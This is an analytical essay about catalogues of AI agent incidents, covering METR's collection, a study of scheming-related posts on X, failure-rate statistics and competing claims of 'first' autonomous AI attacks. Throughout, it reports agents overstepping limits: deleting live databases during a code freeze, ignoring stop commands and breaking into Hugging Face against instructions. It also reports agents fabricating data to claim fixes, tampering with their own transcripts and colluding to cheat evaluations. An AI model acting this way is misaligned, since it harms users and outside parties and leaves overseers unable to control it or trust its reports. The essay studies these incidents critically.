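Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. It judges overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to detect reliably. Using a model makes it easy to apply one standard to every case, but seven of the cases come from Opus 4.7's own system card and another 14 from those of other Claude models. A model might grade behaviour like its own leniently, or accept the reasons behind it. As METR describes the grading, such a bias could move a case within its tier but not into another. METR has published the prompts and scores, so other researchers could repeat the grading with a different model.

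Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That conclusion is true of the collection, but it is weak evidence about agents in general, because METR would be very unlikely to hear of a case in which an agent had erased the evidence. The finding also soon became outdated, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face case later falsified transcript entries in small trials.

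METR collected the cases for a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It says that it stands by its conclusions, and that it marked redactions it considered highly relevant to them. Still, the two anonymous cases may not be the only ones the companies had to share.

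The collection is most useful for showing what kinds of misbehaviour occur. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The Replit and Hugging Face cases fit this pattern.

### Screenshots on X

Most users who see an agent misbehave won't report it to a database, but some will post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched for such posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the work.

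They filtered the posts in four steps.

1. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to misbehaviour or an expression of shock or fear, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model threw out those that were clearly irrelevant. It had instructions to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any text in its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error in cases of doubt. 895 posts scored at least 5.
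4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but the first two steps didn't check for a transcript, so a post with a different kind of image could pass. The third step did check, and a post without a transcript was supposed to score 0.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues count an incident as "scheming-related" if it involves misalignment or concealment. Scheming itself requires both, so not all of the 698 incidents are cases of scheming. In one incident, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug and then made up data to support the claim, "so you'd stop being angry". In another, an agent ignored a user's commands to stop deleting emails but didn't hide anything.

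Most of the incidents, 516 (74%), have the minimum score of 5, which means that scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 was the attack on Shambaugh, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute to the agent's own strategy and not to malicious prompting. The operator's unpublished messages leave more doubt about this than their summary suggests.

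### How far to trust the 698

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. Shaffer Shane and colleagues present this as better than the agreement between the humans. The comparison slightly favors the model, because an average of two people's scores varies less than one person's and is easier to match.

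A bigger problem is that genuine cases are rare. Only about one post in 200 passed the third step. If Opus 4.6 wrongly passed one irrelevant post in every 400, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts, which the researchers picked partly because they contained clear examples, can't detect an error rate that small. The instructions to be conservative should help, but nobody has measured by how much.

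Merging posts about the same incident was also difficult. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This worked well for some famous cases. For example, 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, became one incident. Groups of three or more posts then got a closer inspection, which the paper calls manual, although its software list gives Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

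That inspection split one group of five posts about Replit into five incidents. The paper describes one as the deletion of a live database during a code freeze and another as "a later report of the production database deletion". A third was a later report of a different deletion, and a fourth was a round-up of several agents' failures. The five posts therefore seem to contain only two distinct Replit events. The database deletion happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so the study's dates are when people posted, which isn't always when the incident happened. A handful of such mistakes wouldn't change the total much, but this was one of the few groups examined closely.

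Few of the incidents caused serious harm. In one of the worse cases, Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. In another, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe cases are hard to attribute to scheming, because misunderstanding or poor judgement could explain them just as well.

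Their summaries can also make an event sound larger than it was. They describe an agent called Kiro as causing a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, but Wang and colleagues report that the outage affected one service in mainland China.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. A rise from about two a day to ten is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect people posting more about AI in general or paying more attention to its misbehaviour.

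Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested this with two comparisons. The number of posts that passed the first language model, a rough measure of how much people were discussing such behaviour, rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore became about three times as common relative to discussion of misbehaviour.

They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Without adjustment, incidents grew by about 47% a month. With adjustments for both kinds of post, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which is about 27% a month. Rising attention, measured this way, seems to explain only part of the increase.

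The adjustment could remove too much. If agents really did misbehave more often, people would post more about it, and the model would attribute some of that real increase to attention. It could also remove too little, because the number of posts doesn't measure their quality. The attack on Shambaugh became widely known in the last month of the study, and stories like that may have led users to post full screenshots where they would once have just complained.

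Neither comparison controls for how much people were using agents. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the study, so there were probably many more agent sessions in March than in October. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, better models and changes in reporting as possible causes of the increase, alongside a greater tendency to scheme. Their result supports the claim that well-documented complaints about agents rose quickly, but it can't show whether a given agent became more likely to misbehave on a given task.

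They also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents. This is partly because the standards differ, as many of the 698 caused little or no harm. But it also suggests that searching only the general databases would miss a lot of minor misbehaviour by agents in ordinary use. Screenshots also give an incomplete picture, because users of X include a disproportionate number of programmers and AI enthusiasts, and employees often can't share what happens at work.

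### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times that people ran an agent. What a catalogue contains is roughly

*C* = *N* × *f* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of runs, *f* is the failure rate and *r* is the chance that a failure becomes public and that the compilers find it and include it. A catalogue gives *C*. Without *N* and *r*, nobody can work out *f*.

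The 698 incidents behind the 4.9-fold rise on X are compatible with either a higher failure rate or a slightly lower one, depending on how much the use of agents grew. Suppose that the chance of a failure reaching the study rose 1.7-fold, in line with discussion. The failure rate then rose by a factor of 4.9 / (1.7 × 2) ≈ 1.4 if use doubled over the same period, but fell slightly if use tripled.

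*r* also varies between kinds of failure, which distorts comparisons within a catalogue. Users are likely to notice a deleted database, but they may never notice that an agent exceeded its permissions while finishing a job. Companies that investigate and publish their failures look worse than companies that do neither. Attempts that a safeguard blocks are seldom reported. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limitation after decades of use, and that NASA warns readers not to estimate total frequency from its reports.

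Researchers can calculate a rate if they check every session in a set for failures, as AISI and Anthropic could with their evaluation runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies this approach to transcripts of coding agents. It reports severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and 0.0% of 3,671 transcripts from Transluce.

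The two figures differ greatly, although both are based on a known number of sessions. The difference might come from the models, the tasks or how people came to share their transcripts. Each rate describes the sessions in its own source, and applying it to all coding agents would first require showing that those sessions are typical.

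## What makes an incident a first

Calling an incident the first of its kind requires a list of criteria, a date for each case that meets them, and a search for earlier cases. It doesn't require knowing how often such incidents happen. People who announce a first often leave some of their criteria unstated, so two of them can name different incidents and both be right.

### How added criteria change the answer

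A case is first under a set of criteria if it meets them all and no earlier case does. Adding a criterion can only exclude cases, so either the first case stays the same or a later case becomes the first.

This is why almost any new incident can be a first. Suppose there are 100 earlier incidents and each criterion fits half of them, independently of the others. The chance that no earlier incident meets all *k* criteria is

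(1 − 1/2ᵏ)¹⁰⁰.

If there have been 100 earlier incidents and each criterion independently fits half of them, the chance that none meets every criterion is about 4% for five criteria, 46% for seven and 91% for ten. Real criteria overlap, so it would usually take more of them to reach the same chance, but one sentence can include many. For example, the gym case is very probably the first in which an OpenClaw agent that took its orders through WhatsApp removed a stranger from the waiting list for a Melbourne fitness class.

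A narrow description can be legitimate. A criterion is reasonable if someone could defend it before knowing which case it favours. Requiring harm to a real party easily meets this test. Limiting the claim to Australia is reasonable for an Australian regulator, but not for someone who wants to know what AI systems can now do.

Whether an incident is called the "first known" case also depends on how thoroughly people have searched for earlier cases. No search can fully prove that an incident was first, because a single missed case would refute the claim. If *m* earlier cases qualify and a search has an independent chance *q* of finding each, the probability that it misses them all and leaves the false claim unrefuted is (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With three such cases and a one-in-five chance of finding each, that is about 51%.

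The earliest known case can change when developers search their old records again. Anthropic's July search of its own records put its earliest breach of a real system in April 2026, but a later, much larger search found one from January. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so it could overturn its own claim.

Other common phrases are weaker claims. "First documented" and "first reported" refer to the record, so they can be true even if the same thing happened earlier and nobody wrote it down. "One of the first" is hard to refute because it gives no number. "First-of-its-kind" and "unprecedented" don't specify the kind, so the reader has to guess.

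### What the claimants wrote

The table below gives the wording of the main claims. The Australian claim comes from a headline by the broadcaster ABC, which Slashdot reproduced in *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

| Event | Claimant | Wording | Qualifiers that carry the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Matplotlib maintainer | Shambaugh, as copied in the AI Incident Database | "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild" | "misaligned", "in the wild" |
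| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, full report | "first documented case of a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale" | "documented", "largely", "at scale" |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, announcement | "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention" | "documented", "large-scale", "substantial" |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | "an unprecedented cyber incident" | None |
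| UK tests | AISI | "the first time we have seen" risks of autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world" | All of them |
| Gym waiting list | ABC, via Slashdot | "First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack" | "Known", "Australian" |

In Shambaugh's claim, "in the wild" excludes simulations such as Anthropic's blackmail experiments of 2025. It doesn't exclude Replit's deletion seven months earlier, which was arguably misaligned behaviour in ordinary use. To exclude that too, the claim needs another criterion, such as an attack on a person, which readers have to infer from the context. In the summary that heads his posts, Shambaugh also says the agent acted "autonomously", but in the second post he calls it "entirely possible" that a human prompted it. Schneier reproduced the summary, which omits this doubt.

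Anthropic's claim that the GTG-1002 campaign was a first depends partly on the words "without substantial human intervention". They exclude an earlier case that Anthropic itself reported. In June 2025 it found an attacker using Claude to break into organisations, a practice it called "vibe hacking", but people directed that operation closely. The headline of The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* omits the qualifier about human intervention, and without it the June case could plausibly count as the first instead. Anthropic also claimed that GTG-1002 was the first time an AI agent had got into "confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection". One campaign can be a first in several ways if each has its own criteria.

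Hugging Face claimed the least about its own case. It called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before", which is a statement about one company's experience. Others made it a statement about the world, with fewer and fewer hedges:

- apparently "one of the first documented cases" in which an AI agent drove a cyberattack (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026));
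- "may represent one of the first publicly documented cases" of an AI system escaping a test and breaking into another organisation, if OpenAI's details are accurate (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026));
- "the first known instance of an AI agent handling a breach end-to-end" (CPO Magazine's *Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face During Security Testing*);
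- "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack" (Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026)).

Cybersecurity Dive called the Hugging Face attack a "first-of-its-kind event" but didn't specify the kind. TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* attributed the same phrase to security experts and gave two criteria: the agent had no human operator, and nobody intended the attack. The first criterion is imprecise, since OpenAI had set the agents running. The second is better because it clearly excludes GTG-1002.

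In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, called the attack "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" in anyone's use of a language model for cyber operations. He compared degrees of autonomy rather than claiming a first, so finding an earlier but less autonomous attack would not refute his claim.

AISI's claim shows most clearly how qualifiers work, because each one excludes a different earlier case. Without "in the real-world", the blackmail experiments would come first. Without "we have seen", AISI would have to compare its case with the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier, in which one agent disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. CRN's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* calls "without specific prompting" the key part. That phrase excludes cases in which fraudsters order an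 AI system to deceive someone. But if MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, nobody prompted that agent either, and it presented invented details about a real person as fact. AISI therefore also needs "this clearly", which is a matter of judgement.

AISI has also worded the claim in two other ways. Liu and Gold, reporting for CNN, quote a version about deception "of this severity that was targeted at a real person". According to Scientific American, the institute's report called the episode the clearest example the institute had seen. This last version is the most defensible of the three because it allows for earlier, less clear examples.

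The gym claim changed most as outlets repeated it. The Indian Express (2026) kept both limits and attributed the description "first known autonomous website hack in Australia" to local media. *AI Out of Control*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, reported that the first known autonomous cyberattack by an AI agent "has been recorded in Australia". In that wording, Australia is only the location and no longer limits the claim. The same article later mentions the earlier admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic. ASD, the Australian agency, did not call the incident a first and described only "unapproved modifications" to a booking system.

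Even the claim that the gym case was a national first may not hold. The Otago Daily Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into govt website* reports that the Australian government has since said an OpenAI agent hacked into one of its websites. The gym case is the national first only if that hack happened after 30 April 2026.

Journalists had already reported the Replit, Matplotlib and PocketOS cases before OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures in July. Pinsent Masons described those disclosures as the first reported cases of agents "going rogue", which is wrong under most interpretations of "rogue".

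### Four older cases

Automated systems did damage without step-by-step approval long before 2025. Calling a recent case a first therefore requires a criterion that excludes the older ones. That criterion should follow from what people want to know, and it has little value if it was added only to exclude an awkward precedent.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. Machines filled with copies and slowed to a halt. A common but rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network.

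Nobody approved the worm's individual steps or picked each victim, and the damage went beyond what Morris intended. But a first case must involve an AI system, and the worm tried a fixed list of ways in, including a list of common passwords, without working out a method of its own. Excluding it is justified if the question is whether AI systems choose harmful means, but not if the question is whether unsupervised software can get out of control on other people's computers, which the worm showed in 1988.

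The worm also fails on authorisation, since Morris meant it to enter computers he had no right to use. A US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. Mishcon de Reya point out that the main British computer misuse offence also requires intent to gain unauthorised access, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had. This difference between the Morris and Hugging Face cases doesn't depend on the technology.

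On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code, and a reused setting switched that code back on. The system sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before trading opened, it had sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody acted on them.

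Knight meets more of the criteria than its age would suggest. The system was in live use, no person approved the orders, nobody wanted them, and no recent agent case has a published loss nearly as large. The requirement for an AI system excludes Knight because, like the worm, the program followed fixed rules. A requirement for overreach also excludes it, because sending orders was the system's job, though it did that job disastrously. Both exclusions are principled, but Knight still shows that no recent case was the first time software took a costly action nobody had asked for.

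In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

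The Uber case is harder to exclude. The car used machine learning to recognise objects, so it was an AI system in the OECD's sense, and it killed someone. It was being tested, but the attacks on Hugging Face and on the maintainer in AISI's case also happened during tests, so a rule against tests would exclude those too. The case can fairly be excluded because the car was doing what it was authorised to do. Uber had sent it to drive on that road, and failing to brake was a terrible error within that task. Counting only systems built on language models would also exclude it, but that rule seems arbitrary unless the question is specifically about language models.

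Journalists often call Herzberg the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The word "pedestrian" matters because a Tesla driver had already died in 2016 with Autopilot engaged.

In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters in 2020 during the war in Libya. The panel said the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to an operator. Several news outlets said the attack might be the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people on its own. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone autonomously, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and strike a target without an operator's command.

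The current evidence does not establish that the Kargu-2 chose whom to attack, though better evidence could. Whatever the evidence showed, an attack on enemy fighters would not count as overreach, because people launched the drone for that purpose.

### Twelve cases compared

The next table puts these four beside eight recent cases, in order of the date of the act.

| Case | Actor | Authorisation | Setting | Consequence | Main evidence | Date of act | Date of disclosure |
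|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Program with fixed rules | Misuse; scale unintended | Public internet | Thousands of computers disrupted | Court record | November 1988 | November 1988 |
| Knight Capital | Program with fixed rules | Error within scope | Live trading | Over $460 million lost | Regulator's findings | 1 August 2012 | 1 August 2012 |
| Uber, Tempe | AI system with a safety driver | Error within scope | Test on a public road | One death | NTSB investigation | March 2018 | March 2018 |
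| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Attack ordered by people | War | Disputed | UN panel; maker's denial | 2020 | 2021 |
| Replit | Agent | Breach of a prohibition | Ordinary use | Live data deleted, then restored | Statements by user and company | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| GTG-1002 | Agent; people chose targets | Misuse | Public product | A handful of intrusions | Developer's analysis | Detected September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
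| Anthropic's evaluations | Agents | Error, overreach or both | Evaluation | Real systems entered | Developer's transcripts | From January 2026 | 30 July 2026; January case by 10 September |
| Matplotlib | Agent, probably undirected | Probably overreach | Ordinary use | Personal attack published | Activity records; operator's testimony | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| PocketOS | Agent | Overreach and error | Ordinary use | Rental firms disrupted; data recovered | Founder's account | 24 April 2026 | About a day later |
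| Gym waiting list | Agent | Overreach | Ordinary use | Stranger lost a place | User's own account | 30 April 2026 | Blog post earlier in 2026; press on 10 August |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Breach of explicit instructions | Evaluation | Servers rebuilt, credentials replaced | Both companies' records; outside review | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July; operator named 21 July |
| AISI | Agents | Overreach | Evaluation | No harm found | Tester's transcripts | 25–28 July 2026 | By 6 August 2026 |

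Under a broad definition, a case qualifies if an AI system harmed a real party by doing something no person had approved. The Tempe collision is the first such case in the table. The Tesla crash also qualifies and happened earlier, and a search of industrial accidents might well find something older.

A narrower definition requires that an AI agent exceeded its scope in ordinary use and harmed somebody. Replit's deletion in July 2025 is the first incident in the table to qualify. But five months earlier, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked OpenAI's Operator to find him cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without his approval. If any financial loss counts as harm, the egg purchase came first. Most people would probably want a higher threshold, but they would have to decide where to set it.

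If the harm must fall on someone other than the operator, the first case is the attack on Shambaugh, provided that the operator didn't order it and that a published personal attack counts as harm. Someone who considers a 75% chance that the operator didn't order it too low would choose PocketOS instead, whose customers had people waiting for cars. The PocketOS incident happened six days before the gym case.

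A third definition leaves out the requirement for ordinary use. It covers any case in which an AI agent got into an outside organisation's private systems although nobody had chosen that organisation as a target. This excludes GTG-1002, because people picked the victims. The first case could then be either Anthropic's evaluations or the Hugging Face intrusion, depending on which date counts.

### The act or the disclosure

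If incidents are ordered by when the AI acted, Anthropic's January 2026 case comes first. The next is from April, the earliest of the cases Anthropic disclosed in July. On 13 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs used someone else's leaked token to search Hugging Face. The main break-in at Hugging Face came two months later.

The order is almost reversed if the incidents are ranked by date of disclosure. The public learned of the July break-in on 16 July, of Anthropic's April case on 30 July, of OpenAI's May activity in August, and of Anthropic's January case, the earliest, in September.

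In late July, CPO Magazine wrote of the "first known instance" of an agent carrying out a breach from end to end. That was fair given what was known then, but it is no longer true if incidents are ordered by when the agents acted. The Cloud Security Alliance's claim that month used the words "publicly documented", which order incidents by when they were disclosed, so Anthropic's later announcements don't affect it. However, the claim holds only if "autonomous" is defined strictly, because Anthropic had publicly documented GTG-1002 eight months earlier.

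Mishcon de Reya's version also requires the AI system to have escaped a test environment. This excludes the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, since those agents used a connection that was already open. Whether an agent had to break out matters much more to people who design sandboxes than to a company whose database the agent has entered.

The date of the act is better for tracing what AI systems could do and when, while the date of disclosure matters more for judging what regulators and other companies could have known. OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's January case before July, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

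Some cases need a third date. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, but the attackers must have started earlier. The Hugging Face intrusion needs a fourth, because the public learned of it five days before learning whose agents were responsible.

Wrong or mismatched dates can also change the order of incidents. Mishcon de Reya's article misprints the date of OpenAI's announcement as 21 July 2025, and a catalogue that copied the error would place the Hugging Face case before GTG-1002. The OECD's monitor lists the gym case under 10 August 2026, when the press reported it. Sorted by that date, the case follows the Hugging Face break-in, although the agent cancelled the stranger's place about ten weeks before.

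Ordering incidents by the date of the act also favors companies with good archives. The earliest known act is likely to come from one of them, even if someone else's agent acted first. Developers keep transcripts of their evaluations and can go back through them, as Anthropic did. A small business whose agent did something similar in 2025 may have kept no record or never noticed, so more searching may not remove the bias.

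### Who gains from a dramatic claim

Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the July disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful new products. The suspicion has some basis. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and, in the same description, mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the attackers had used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and recommended that security teams try AI for defense.

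Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing the agents as acting on their own takes some of the blame off OpenAI, because "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." A developer that wants to impress customers or avoid blame would stress that its AI system acted by itself, so that part of its account most needs outside evidence.

Cools was speaking in July, before the reviews came out. The reviews support his claim that people had switched off the safeguards, but not his claim that the system had followed specific instructions. The agents broke their instructions and knew that Hugging Face was out of scope.

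The Hugging Face disclosure is unlikely to have been a deliberate stunt. The victim published first, and its investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to stay anonymous. The admission also hurt OpenAI. Mishcon de Reya think the reported actions would probably have fallen under American computer-crime law if a person had carried them out. Members of Congress introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to TechTarget. OpenAI told a security conference in August that it was "consciously slowing down research", including work on its newest model, Axios reported.

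OpenAI may still have chosen its words with its image in mind, since a company that has to admit to something can describe it in the most flattering way available. Victims and commentators have interests too. Suffering an unprecedented attack is less embarrassing than suffering an ordinary one. Hugging Face, which promotes openly available models, also presented its use of one in the investigation as a lesson for other defenders. Among the commentators, the Cloud Security Alliance sells security training.

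AISI doesn't sell models, which makes it a useful check on the companies that do. It saw two developers' models take unsanctioned action against real targets, in tests that neither developer ran. It has some reason to want its findings noticed, because it is a public body whose purpose is to find such behaviour. But it also wrote that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions, which suggests that it wasn't just seeking publicity.

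The Hugging Face intrusion has the best independent evidence of the claimed firsts. The victim's logs establish that it happened, and the review by METR and Redwood Research supports the claim that agents chose the target and organised the attack. The review included a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, but OpenAI helped set the review's limits. According to Redwood Research, the agreement restricted it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover the message boards in use since May or the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

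The reviewers estimated that their free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. That is a large contribution from the company under review. The reviewers relied on those models to read the transcripts, which is more reason to doubt particular details than the main findings, because the victim's records independently confirm the attack.

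The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called on companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would help show whether an agent's behaviour came from its training or from an unusual test, which investigators can't determine from an account of one week's activity.

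The other claims have less outside support. AISI intends to have METR review its case, but the two had not agreed on the scope when AISI published its account. In the GTG-1002 claim, the words "largely" and "substantial" rest on measurements that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, though it did voluntarily disclose Claude's errors. Shambaugh had no product to sell, but his claim depends heavily on the operator's word.

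Even a thorough review of one incident would not test whether it was the first. The METR and Redwood investigators examined what OpenAI's agents did in July, and their job did not include looking for earlier breaches at other companies. To properly test whether an incident was the first, someone independent would have to search every major developer's transcripts, as Anthropic searched its own, using one definition of what counts as an incident.
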